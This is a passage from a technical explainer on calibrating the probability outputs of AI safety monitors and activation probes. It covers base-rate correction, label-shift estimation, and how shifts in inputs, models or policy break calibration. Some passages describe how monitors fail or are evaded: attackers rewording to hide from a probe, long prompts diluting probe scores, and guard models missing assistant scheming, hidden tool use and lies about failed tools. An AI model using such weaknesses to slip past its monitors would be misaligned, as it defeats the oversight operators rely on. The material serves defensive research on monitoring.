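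The theorem on Platt scaling covers the case where g is a probit curve, possibly stretched or shifted. Averaging a probit curve over normal noise gives a flatter probit curve, so a new slope and offset inside g are enough to produce the angular predictor. As the held-out set grows, Platt scaling converges to this predictor and so becomes calibrated and the best map available. The logistic sigmoid is close enough to a probit for the result to hold approximately. The theorem does not apply if the true curve has a floor or a jump.

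Platt scaling can need many held-out labels to produce well-calibrated probabilities. In a simulation with a logistic link, 1,000 training examples and 2,000 features, its probabilities were poorly calibrated with 100 held-out labels but well calibrated with 20,000. Simulations with two-valued and uniform inputs gave similar results, so the findings may not depend on exactly Gaussian inputs.

The estimate of the angle was unstable on real features, so Li and Sur simulated labels from a logistic curve and supplied the true angle. One of these tests used numerical representations of newsgroup posts, with 800 training examples and 384 features. The uncalibrated model had an ECE of 13.9%. Platt scaling reduced it to 9.3% with 100 held-out labels and 6.8% with 500, while the angular predictor reduced it to 2.5%. An operator who had to estimate the angle could not count on reaching 2.5%. Because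 the simulated curve was logistic, the test also did not measure calibration under a wrong link.

### Matching average confidence to accuracy

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, keep the single temperature but choose it differently. Temperature scaling minimises log loss, which treats the labels as if a logistic curve had generated them. Expectation consistency instead finds the T at which the average confidence in the predicted label equals the fraction of correct predictions on the calibration set. For a monitor with two classes, that condition is

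average of max(q, 1 − q) = accuracy.

Average confidence falls as T rises, so a simple search by repeated halving finds the answer.

They compared temperature scaling with expectation consistency on simulated data with three true links: one logistic, one a straight line between 0 and 1, and one that jumped from 0 to ½ and then to 1. Expectation consistency had the lower ECE every time. The difference was only about 0.01 percentage points with the logistic link, but larger with the other two. For the link with jumps, the two methods' temperatures differed by about 30% at 20 examples per feature. The advantage nearly disappeared on real images, where temperature scaling left an ECE of 1.5% to 5.3% across eight combinations of network and dataset, and expectation consistency left 1.3% to 4.8%.

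A lower ECE of this kind may not help an operator who cares about low probabilities of harm. In the three-score example, the monitor's average confidence is 0.799 and its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.817, so expectation consistency makes it more confident, with T = 0.865. The three probabilities become 0.013, 0.121 and 0.585, and ECE falls from 3.5% to 2.4%. But the probability at the lowest score falls from 0.024 to 0.013, further from the true rate of 0.05. An operator who blocks messages with probabilities above 0.02 would now let through every message with that score.

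### Flexibility costs labels

In the three-score table, the flexible methods have unlimited labels. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested recalibration with fewer. They trained nine kinds of classifier on eight two-class problems, recalibrated them on sets of 32 to 8,192 cases, and measured the squared error. Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression for every kind of classifier when the calibration set had fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 cases. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was always at least as good.

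For logistic regression, neither method helped much even with the largest calibration sets, and both made the probabilities worse with small ones. Those models had at most about 200 features and 4,000 training examples, so they showed little of the overconfidence that affects probes with thousands of weights. The finding suggests that link errors were small in those eight problems, at least by squared error, which gives little weight to errors in probabilities near zero.

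Sampling error can make recalibrated probabilities less accurate than the originals. Suppose an operator applies Platt scaling to the calibrated monitor in the first section's table, using 1,000 new messages, of which about 84 are harmful. The correct slope is 1 and the correct offset is 0, but the estimates will differ from these values by chance. Under the usual large-sample approximation, the 95% range for the recalibrated probability is about 0.0055 to 0.018 for messages originally at 0.01, and about 0.83 to 0.94 for those at 0.90.

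A threshold of 1,000 cases is also a poor guide when harm is rare. In the 2005 study, the rarer class made up at least 3% of the cases, so 1,000 cases included about 30 or more examples of it. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 messages contains about one harmful example, which is too few for any method to learn a calibration curve.

Isotonic regression can give overconfident probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of the scale. Suppose one in 200 of the lowest-scoring messages is harmful. In a calibration set sorted by score, an average of 199 harmless messages then come before the first harmful one, and isotonic regression assigns them all a probability of exactly 0. By the 3/n rule from the section on measurement, 199 harmless messages are compatible with a harmful rate as high as 1.5%. At the other end, every message that scores above the highest-scoring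 harmless message in the calibration set gets a probability of exactly 1.

More recent evidence also favours Platt scaling on small held-out sets. In Li and Sur's six main tests with real features and simulated labels, Platt scaling had a lower ECE than isotonic regression in four tests with 100 held-out labels and in all six with 500. However, the true curve was logistic in every test, which gave Platt scaling an advantage because it assumes that shape, while isotonic regression has to estimate it from the data.

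When labels are scarce, cross-validation makes it possible to use the same labels for both training and recalibration. Kull and colleagues split the data into three parts, trained a model on two and fitted the recalibration map on the third. They repeated this for each part and averaged the three recalibrated outputs. Checking the result still requires labels that were not used in this procedure.

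### What theory guarantees without assuming a curve

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that no recalibration method with a one-to-one map becomes calibrated for every monitor and every distribution of messages as the calibration set grows. A one-to-one map always gives different scores different probabilities. Temperature, Platt and beta calibration normally produce such maps.

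Suppose scores are so fine-grained that no two messages share one. Every score might have a harm rate of 50%, or each score might be either always harmful or always harmless, in a pattern too erratic to predict. A calibration set contains at most one label for each score, so the data would look alike in both cases. A one-to-one map has to give the correct probability for each score separately, and it can't do that in both cases. If the guarantee has to hold with 90% probability, the margin of error can never shrink below 20 percentage points.

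Binning avoids the problem because it only has to estimate the average rate in each bin, which is about 50% in both worlds. For B bins, Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every bin's observed fraction is within

√(2·V·log(3B/α) / N) + 3·log(3B/α) / N

of the true rate. Here N is the number of calibration messages in the bin, and V is y(1 − y), where y is the observed fraction harmful. The operator must choose the bin boundaries without using the labels that estimate the rates. For bins of equal count, the paper sets aside a small part of the calibration set to choose them.

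With ten bins, 1,000 labels in each and α = 0.1, the margin is 7.1 percentage points if half of a bin's labelled messages are harmful, 2.8 if 1% are and 1.7 if none are. Even with 10,000 labels in total, the formula's guarantee is therefore too weak to support a blocking threshold of 0.01. The formula is cautious, however, and for a bin with no harmful messages, an exact binomial calculation that still allows for ten bins puts the upper limit at about 0.5%.

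The impossibility result shows that Platt scaling's success depends on an assumption about how harm rates vary with the monitor's score, which the operator has to justify. Platt scaling may still work in practice, since harm rates probably change fairly smoothly with the score. Gupta and colleagues conjecture, without proving, that the same limit applies to every parametric method with continuous output. Their theorem does not rule out a guarantee for isotonic regression, because isotonic regression can assign the same probability to different scores.

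Binning's guarantee, like the other methods, relies on calibration and deployment messages coming from the same distribution. If an operator fits a map to a benchmark in which half the prompts are attacks, even a perfect fit gives only the harm rates of that benchmark. Collecting more labels from the benchmark would make the estimates of those rates more precise, but it wouldn't make them right for live traffic.

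## What happens when harm is rarer in deployment than in the test set?

Developers often deliberately make harmful examples more common in safety datasets than in live traffic, so that they have enough of them. For example, *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated probes for high-stakes conversations on four datasets, each split evenly between high-stakes and other conversations.

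Sensitive content can be thousands of times rarer in ordinary traffic than in a test set. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicide or self-harm, and notes that OpenAI calls these numbers rough. These rates measure distress, not misuse, so they give only a sense of scale. The base rate also depends on the unit, since the rate for psychosis or mania is seven times as high per user as per message.

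### The log-odds correction

Let π be the fraction of harmful messages in the test set and x everything the monitor reads about a message. Bayes' rule gives the odds of harm as

P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)].

In base-rate shift, harmful and harmless messages each look as they did before, so the second factor stays the same. Only the first factor changes, from π / (1 − π) to π′ / (1 − π′), where π′ is the new base rate. Taking logarithms gives

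new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(π′) − logit(π),

where logit(π) = log(π / (1 − π)). (A language model's logits, mentioned earlier, are a different use of the word.) Every score moves by the same amount.

For a balanced test set, logit(π) is zero. If one deployed message in 1,000 is harmful, logit(π′) is −6.9, so the correction divides all the odds by 999. A calibrated probability of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. The correction reduces these odds to 99/999, or about 0.099, which is a probability of 9%.

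| Calibrated probability on a balanced set | If 1% of traffic is harmful | If 0.1% is | If 0.01% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.90 | 0.083 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.091 |

If the base rate is 0.1%, an operator who should block at a 1% chance of harm therefore has to set the threshold at 0.91 on the uncorrected scale. With a threshold of 0.01 on that scale, the monitor would block even messages with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful.

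On labelled traffic, the uncorrected monitor would have a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of −6.9.

The correction magnifies small errors in scores near 1. On a balanced set, 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than one percentage point, but at a base rate of 0.1% they become 9% and 50%. Telling these scores apart requires knowing how often harmless messages get very high scores, and a balanced test set may contain too few harmless messages to show it. The largest test sets that Pona and colleagues used had 500 examples, about 250 of them negative. If a monitor flagged none of 250 harmless messages, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the 3/n rule. At a base rate of 0.1%, the fraction of flagged messages that are harmful could then be anywhere from about 8% to 100%, even if the monitor caught every harmful message.

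*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes a similar calculation for choosing a threshold. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set any finite threshold. For a rate of 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000, as in the earlier check of cleared messages. A 5% false-alarm rate would be of little use when harm is this rare, because it would produce about 50 false alarms for every harmful message.

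### Class weights and oversampling

Developers who train on data with few harmful examples often rebalance the classes. They may give harmful examples more weight in the loss or oversample them by adding copies. Suppose harmful examples have weight c₁ and harmless ones c₀, and a fraction g of the messages with a certain input are harmful. If the monitor gives them probability p, their average loss is

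−c₁·g·log p − c₀·(1 − g)·log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = (c₁ / c₀) × g / (1 − g).

The weights therefore add log(c₁/c₀) to the log-odds. "Balanced" weights give both classes equal total weight, so c₁/c₀ = (1 − π)/π and they add −logit(π). Duplicating harmful examples until the classes are equal in size has the same effect.

When correcting the monitor's probabilities, the developer has to use the training base rate after rebalancing. Suppose 10% of the training examples are harmful, the developer weights the two classes equally, and 0.1% of deployed messages are harmful. The weighting raises the training base rate to 50%, so the developer should correct from 50% to 0.1%. Correcting from 10% instead would leave all the odds of harm nine times too high.

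Medical data show the predicted offset. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained risk models on ten clinical datasets after making the two classes equally common. One was a logistic model of coronary artery disease, which 11.1% of the patients had. Trained on the original data, it had a calibration intercept of 0.05 and a slope of 1.02 on held-out patients. After oversampling, the intercept was −2.08 and the slope 0.98. Since logit(0.111) is also −2.08, subtracting the offset would have removed almost all the miscalibration. AUROC was 0.76 for both versions of the model.

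The slope also changed in other datasets. For a logistic model of raised ketone levels in people with diabetes, it fell from 0.99 to 0.89 with oversampling and to 0.74 with undersampling, which discards cases from the larger class. Undersampling leaves fewer examples per feature, so the overconfidence described earlier may explain part of the drop to 0.74. Andersen and colleagues did not systematically test recalibration, but they cite simulations in which standard recalibration could not fully repair models trained on rebalanced data.

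A misspecified link can also change the slope. Suppose a developer fits a logistic monitor with balanced weights to the deployment mix of the three-score example (90%, 8% and 2% of messages), then subtracts the offset of 2.67.

| Raw score | True rate | Ordinary fit | Balanced fit after the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.460 | 0.387 |

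The weight on the raw score falls from 1.43 to 1.26, so the balanced fit understates the risk at the highest score even more than the ordinary fit does. Fithian and Hastie (2013) explain why in *Local case-control sampling*. Logistic regression gives the most weight to inputs with probabilities near 0.5, where a change in log-odds changes the probability most. Balancing raises the rate of harm at the lowest score from 5% to 43% and at the highest from 60% to 96%, so the fit follows the low-scoring messages more closely and the high-scoring ones less.

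The effect can reverse a conclusion. In Fithian and Hastie's invented example, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A logistic model without an interaction term gives oatmeal a weight of 1.4 when fitted to the whole population. The same model gives it a weight of −0.83 when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and correcting the intercept can't change the sign of that weight.

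The remedy they describe is to weight each sampled example by the inverse of its chance of selection. This recovers the fit to the full population but makes the estimates noisier. A developer can do this only if the examples were sampled from the population by a known rule. Prompts that a red team or a language model wrote for the training set have no such selection probabilities.

### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled traffic

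The correction requires the base rate in deployment, but the operator may have no deployment labels from which to calculate it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models when some of the data are missing, in this case the labels.

1. Start with the training base rate as the estimate.
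2. Correct every message's original probability with the log-odds formula, using the current estimate as the new base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the messages. This average is the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a monitor gives only two outputs, 0.9 and 0.1, and is calibrated on a balanced set where it gives each to half the messages. It therefore gives 0.9 to 90% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones. If those rates hold in deployment but only 10% of messages are harmful, 18% of traffic gets 0.9. The average output is 0.244, which is the first new estimate of the harmful share. Adjusting the outputs to each new estimate and averaging again gives 0.162, 0.132 and 0.117, converging to the correct value of 0.10.

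*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains that this method uses the monitor's outputs in place of the true probabilities under the training distribution. It is therefore reliable only if the monitor is well calibrated on that distribution.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, avoid this requirement by using the monitor's error rates, which they measure on held-out labelled data. Let TPR be the fraction of harmful messages that the monitor flags and FPR the fraction of harmless ones. If a fraction q of deployed messages are flagged, then

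q = TPR × π′ + FPR × (1 − π′), so π′ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, the same as EM. The general method handles any number of classes by inverting the confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each predicted class. It works even if the monitor is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the monitor flags harmful and harmless messages at different rates.

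Saerens and colleagues compared EM with an older version of the confusion-matrix method. They trained neural networks on simulated data with equal classes and applied them to test sets of 1,000 cases. When the true rate was 20%, EM gave an average estimate of 21.4% and the confusion matrix gave 24.2%. When the true rate was 10%, the averages were 14.7% and 18.1%. The older version used error rates measured on the training data, which tend to be too low. This probably explains part of its larger error. Lipton and colleagues measure error rates on separate data. The lowest rate Saerens and colleagues tested was 10%, and both methods had their largest errors there, relative to the true rate.

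### Why the estimates fail when harm is very rare

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones, and 0.1% of traffic is harmful. It flags 2.09% of messages, and harmful messages account for only 0.09 points of that. If the operator believes that the false-positive rate is 1%, the formula gives

(0.0209 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.012.

The estimated base rate is 1.2%, twelve times the true rate. If the operator instead believes the false-positive rate is 3%, the estimate is about −1%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative values with zero when they use the estimates to retrain a classifier, but a base rate of zero would make every corrected probability zero.

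EM has the same weakness. On a balanced set, a monitor with these true error rates should output 0.978 for flagged messages. If it instead outputs 0.989, which would be correct for a false-positive rate of 1%, it is only about one percentage point off on that set, but EM also converges to a base rate of about 1.2%. After correction with that rate, the monitor reports a 53% chance of harm for flagged messages, although only 4% of them are harmful.

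Labelling more messages improves the base-rate estimate slowly. To estimate the base rate to within 0.05 percentage points, the operator must know the false-positive rate to within about 0.044 points. When that rate is 2%, this takes about 390,000 labelled harmless messages. With a monitor that flagged only 0.1% of harmless messages and still caught 90% of harmful ones, the operator would need about 19,000.

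Labelling a random sample of traffic and counting the harmful messages takes fewer labels. It reaches the same margin of 0.05 points with about 15,000 labelled messages, around 15 of which would be harmful. Reviewers have to be extremely accurate, because marking one harmless message in 1,000 as harmful would double the estimate. OpenAI describes its mental-health conversations as difficult to detect and measure because they are so rare. If 0.01% of messages were real cases, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce as many false alarms as there are real cases.

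### When harmful messages stop looking the same

The correction and both estimation methods assume that harmful messages look the same in deployment as in the labelled data, and that harmless ones do too. Saerens and colleagues state this as a condition that selection for the training set must depend only on an example's class. A safety dataset can easily fail this condition even before any attacker adapts to the monitor. For instance, the probes in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* learned from 8,000 queries written by a language model, and real high-stakes conversations may look different.

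The harmless class can differ as well. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones, and harmless long inputs that trigger false alarms would change the false-positive rate in the formula. (The next section discusses such changes in the inputs.)

The assumption is plausible in medicine because diseases usually cause the same symptoms when they become more common. But attackers have a reason to change their wording when a monitor blocks them. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of known attacks and 1% of harmless messages, and attacks make up 0.1% of traffic. Attackers then find wordings that reduce the detection rate to 30%, and attacks become three times as common.

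| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Share of traffic flagged | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| Estimated base rate | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Harmful share of unflagged messages | 0.01% | 0.21% |

The lower detection rate cancels the increase in attacks, so the share of flagged traffic hardly changes and the estimated base rate stays at 0.1%. The corrected probability for unflagged messages also stays at 0.01%, although those messages are now about 21 times as likely to be harmful.

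These probabilities would be wrong even with the true base rate. With π′ = 0.3%, the formula gives unflagged messages a probability of 0.03%, a seventh of the correct value, because it uses the old detection rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by reweighting the labelled examples to the estimated base rate and comparing their features with those of deployed messages. That comparison is unlikely to detect this attack, because the reworded messages make up only 0.3% of the traffic.

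## What happens when the inputs, the monitored model or the policy change?

Base-rate shift is simple to correct because it moves every score by the same amount. Other changes can affect two messages with the same score in opposite ways. This can happen when users start writing in new languages or pasting in longer documents, when developers update the monitored model, or when operators rewrite the content policy.

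### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a monitor outputs 0.5 for some English messages and for some translated ones. Of the English messages, 80% are harmful, and of the translated ones, 20%. The test set contains equal numbers of each, so half of the messages at 0.5 are harmful and the monitor is calibrated. In deployment, 90% of the messages at 0.5 are translated. The fraction that are harmful is now

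0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

The monitor still outputs 0.5, almost twice the true rate, although neither kind of message has become more or less harmful. This is covariate shift. Among messages that receive any given output p, the harm rate is the average of the groups' harm rates, weighted by each group's share of those messages. Calibration on a test set only requires that average to equal p for the test set's mix of groups.

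A monitor that output the true probabilities, 0.8 for the English messages and 0.2 for the translated ones, would stay calibrated whatever the mix.

Recalibrating the first monitor on labelled deployment traffic would restore its calibration by changing its output from 0.5 to 0.26, but 0.26 is wrong for both groups. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 3 and a miss as a loss of 7, so the operator should block above 0.3. With 1,000 messages at 0.26, the operator lets them all through, for a total loss of 1,820. Blocking only the 100 English messages would have reduced the loss to 1,320.

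Mistaking covariate shift for base-rate shift can make a monitor's probabilities less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. In the example of the monitor that correctly outputs 0.8 and 0.2, the base rate falls from 50% to 26% when 90% of messages are translated. Applying the log-odds correction for that fall would change 0.8 to 0.58 and 0.2 to 0.08, although the original probabilities were still correct. The error is even larger if the operator estimates the new base rate from unlabelled traffic. Under base-rate shift, at least 20% of all messages would get 0.8, because 20% of harmless messages did before the shift. Only 10% of all messages now get 0.8, so EM converges to a base rate of zero, and every corrected probability becomes zero.

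### Long prompts and unforeseen failures

A shift in inputs can strongly affect a monitor, as it did with probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, set one threshold for each, and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the results for three probes. The last column, calculated from the probes' error rates, gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of harm.

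| Probe | Inputs | Attacks missed | Harmless traffic flagged | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averages over tokens | Short | 13.7% | 1.05% | 82 |
| | Long | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.7 |
| 20 heads, each takes its highest token | Short | 9.5% | 1.1% | 81 |
| | Long | 0% | 82% | 1.2 |
| Attention within short windows, takes the highest | Short | 8.6% | 0.7% | 131 |
| | Long | 3.0% | 1.2% | 79 |

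The linear probe fails because averaging token scores dilutes the attack. Suppose a harmful request of 1,000 tokens has an average score of 5, which gives a probability of 0.993. If 900,000 tokens of ordinary code with an average score of −5 surround it, the overall average is −4.99 and the probability falls to 0.007.

Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution but makes a false alarm more likely on a long harmless prompt. If each stretch of ten harmless tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would cross it 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 9% of the time.

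Kramár and colleagues measured error rates at a threshold, not calibration, but their figures limit what a calibrated probability could be. If 0.1% of both short and long prompts are attacks, a short prompt flagged by the linear probe has a 7.6% chance of being one. A flagged long prompt has a 0.17% chance. No single probability for flagged prompts fits both. (The long attacks came from different requests than the short ones, so length may not explain the whole difference.)

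Training on long prompts cut the share of long attacks that an attention probe missed from 88% to 1.3%, but the training cost 22 times as much. The windowed probe in the table came close to that miss rate without any long training examples.

Developers can foresee long prompts and train on them. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) covers failures that developers did not foresee. Commercial guard models are trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a kind of failure new to them. For their benchmark, MOOD, the researchers therefore trained their own guard models on a dataset with no examples of seven kinds of failure, then tested them on those seven.

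They set each threshold so that the guard model flagged 1% of safe conversations like those in its training data. At that threshold, a guard model with 9 billion parameters caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. It caught 83% of conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user, 50% of those with extreme sycophancy, 46% of jailbreaks and 37% of those with scheming. It caught under 3% of conversations in which the assistant hid its use of tools, 0.6% of those in which it lied about missing or failed tools, and none with insecure code. The average over the seven unforeseen failures is 31%. (The 39% that Feng and colleagues report also counts the familiar kind.)

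The guard model was less likely to flag a lie about a failed tool call than an ordinary safe conversation. Tool calls in the training data always succeeded and were safe, and the guard model apparently generalised this to all tool calls. Good calibration on the training distribution would not have helped, because it does not constrain the output for inputs that never occur in that distribution.

Feng and colleagues also tried adding a measure of how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe training conversations. This raised the average over the seven failures from 31% to 38%. However, the combined score also flagged 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone had flagged none of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut that rate to 7.6%. Because the combined score is a weighted sum of the guard model's score and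 a distance, it is no longer a log-odds. To get a probability from it, an operator would need to fit a new mapping from score to probability, using labelled examples of the unforeseen failures.

MOOD measures recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which depends only on how the scores rank conversations. The guard model's probabilities for the unforeseen failures could therefore be somewhat better or worse calibrated than its recall suggests.

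### Calibration under shift, measured directly

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured calibration under input shift on satellite and aerial images. They used the same design as a safety probe, training a linear classifier on the internal representation of each of 16 image models with fixed weights, for four tasks with 10 to 45 classes. They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

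On clean images, the classifiers were about 84% accurate and their average top-label ECE was below 4%. At the third level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%. ECE rose to 40% for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and to 24% for models pretrained on ordinary photographs. Almost every classifier became overconfident. Motion blur had a milder effect. At the same level, 13 of the 16 classifiers still had an ECE below 20%.

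Temperature scaling did not help. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, because a developer has no corrupted images at that point. Under the third level of cloud, scaling raised the two ECE figures from 40.0% to 40.3% and from 24.1% to 25.1%. The temperature was fitted to correct the small error on clean images, so it does not account for the effect of clouds.

Their other remedies only partly worked. Averaging five separately trained classifiers reduced ECE somewhat at moderate severity, but for one model it made calibration worse at the highest severity. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which averages over many plausible classifiers, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clean images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%.

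Choosing the classifier with the best calibration on clean data would not have helped much either. The correlation between the ranking by ECE on clean images and the ranking under cloud was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On clean images, setting aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence for a second check raised accuracy on the rest. That gain shrank to nothing as the corruption got worse, because many of the errors had high confidence. A safety operator who sends only cases with mid-range probabilities to a language model also assumes that confident predictions are rarely wrong.

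When the inputs were corrupted, the internal representations of the satellite models changed less than those of the photograph models, and the satellite models' classifiers stayed more confident. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that a classifier stays confident because the representation it receives barely changes. Their evidence is a correlation across 15 models, but one model with a stable representation was the least overconfident of all.

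These results show that a linear classifier can have an ECE of 4% on its own test set and ten times that on altered inputs, and that recalibrating on the original data doesn't prevent the increase. They don't show how large the error would be for a text monitor. The corruptions are synthetic, and the strongest cloud covers the whole image, so the right answer may no longer be recoverable.

### When the monitored model changes

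A probe takes its inputs from the model it monitors, so updating that model can change the probe's output even when the message text stays the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, make the most alarming claim about such updates. They trained logistic classifiers to detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings (the last token's activations, scaled to length 1). They used 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, and held out 2,000 for testing.

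The study simulated language model updates by altering the test embeddings while keeping the classifier fixed, instead of updating the models themselves. One version added random noise to each coordinate, another added the same vector to every embedding, and a third rotated the embeddings. A number σ sets the size of the change.

With σ below 0.01, AUROC hardly fell. At a σ of about 0.02, AUROC dropped from around 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but mean confidence in the predicted label fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Among the wrong predictions, 72% had a confidence above 0.8. Predictions with 90% confidence were right 56% of the time.

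Confidence can stay high after such a collapse because the sigmoid depends only on the score. Random noise in the embedding adds random noise to the score. This may change a score from −3 to 3, which raises the probability of toxicity from 0.05 to 0.95. The new score is indistinguishable from that of a clearly toxic comment.

How small a change causes the collapse is much less certain. Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as turning the embedding by about 1 degree. Their appendix, however, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. The total length of that noise is about

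0.02 × √896 = 0.60.

The embedding has length 1 and the noise is nearly perpendicular to it, so the noise turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. At σ = 0.15, the largest setting listed in the appendix, the angle is about 77 degrees and the result is mostly noise. A 1-degree turn matches the second version, in which the added vector has a total length of 0.02.

But the second version, which adds the same vector to every embedding, should hardly affect AUROC. It adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking stays the same apart from small effects of rescaling to length 1. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report an AUROC between about 0.46 and 0.52 for all three versions at the largest drift, a result that can't be explained from their equations.

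Their explanation of the threshold has a similar problem. They calculate that at σ = 0.02 the squared score is about 2.8 times the variance of the noise, and they treat a ratio of 3 as the point below which classification falls to chance. But at a ratio of 2.8, normally distributed noise would change the sign of a typical score only about 5% of the time.

The calibration figures are also inconsistent. The text reports that ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6%, while the calibration plots give 6.1% and 26.9%. The 1.2% is hard to reconcile with the other results because, if the scores in each class were normal with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.90 would mean an accuracy of at most 82%, three points below the mean confidence of 0.85. The text also reports that 38.4% of all test comments were high-confidence errors. Given an accuracy of 51.7%, that would be 80% of the errors, not 72%.

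The fall in average confidence from 0.85 to 0.73 is easy to detect, although Sahoo and colleagues call these failures silent on the grounds that an operator watching average confidence would not notice them. Confidence always lies between 0.5 and 1, so with 2,000 comments before the change and 2,000 after, the fall is at least 15 times its standard error. An operator would see that something had changed but could not tell from confidence alone that the classifier had become useless.

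Sahoo and colleagues say they do not know how large drift is in real updates. Duan (2026) tested real updates in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Duan trained linear probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that warrant refusal. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and ran the unchanged probes on the new activations, which gave 2,520 comparisons across layers and repetitions.

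| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share losing at least 0.05 | Share ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (fewer bits per weight), three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA) | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| The same on a quantised model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Fine-tuning often made the probes worse, but they typically stayed well above chance. The loss depended on the task. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for probes that detect personal information, and in 8% for probes that detect prompts that warrant refusal. Losses were larger at the strict thresholds that operators tend to use. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, while the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

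Probes retrained on the updated activations recovered most of the loss, so the activations still contained the information about harm, but in a different direction from the original probe's weights. In the earlier probit example, a tilt of 30 degrees lowered the true frequency for a reported probability of 95% to 84%, and a tilt of 60 degrees would lower it to 66%.

Duan's main results concern ranking, so the small changes after quantisation do not show that the probabilities stayed correct. If an update added 1 to every log-odds score, AUROC would not change, but a probability of 0.01 would become 0.027 and one of 0.5 would become 0.73. An operator who blocks at 0.02 would then start blocking inputs that the monitor had previously given a probability of 0.01.

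Replacing the model is a bigger change. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth. The probes performed at chance because the two models' coordinates have no common meaning. Bakker and Louizos then described each input by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of example inputs, which both models process. A probe trained on these angles in one model can run on another.

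For unsafe responses to one set of prompts, these probes had an AUROC of 0.95 on the model they came from and 0.86 on other models in the same pool of six. On two newer models from other families, it was 0.63 and 0.58, with wide margins of error. Bakker and Louizos call their best transfer method "calibrated", by which they mean that it chooses the source probe with the highest AUROC on other models. They report AUROC and recall at a 10% false-positive rate, neither of which measures whether a transferred probability is accurate.

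Their data also give a separate reason to doubt it. On those prompts, only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' responses were unsafe. The base rate of harmful output depends on the model, so changing the model can shift the base rate even when users send the same prompts. A probe moved from a model that produces unsafe responses more often would then overstate the risk, even if it ranked the responses perfectly.

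### When the policy changes

A new content policy causes concept shift by changing the correct labels for the same comments. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, crowdworkers gave each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and the researchers used a cut-off of 0.5 to decide which comments were toxic. A service that set the cut-off at 0.3 would count more of the same comments as toxic, so a probability calibrated for the 0.5 cut-off would be too low.

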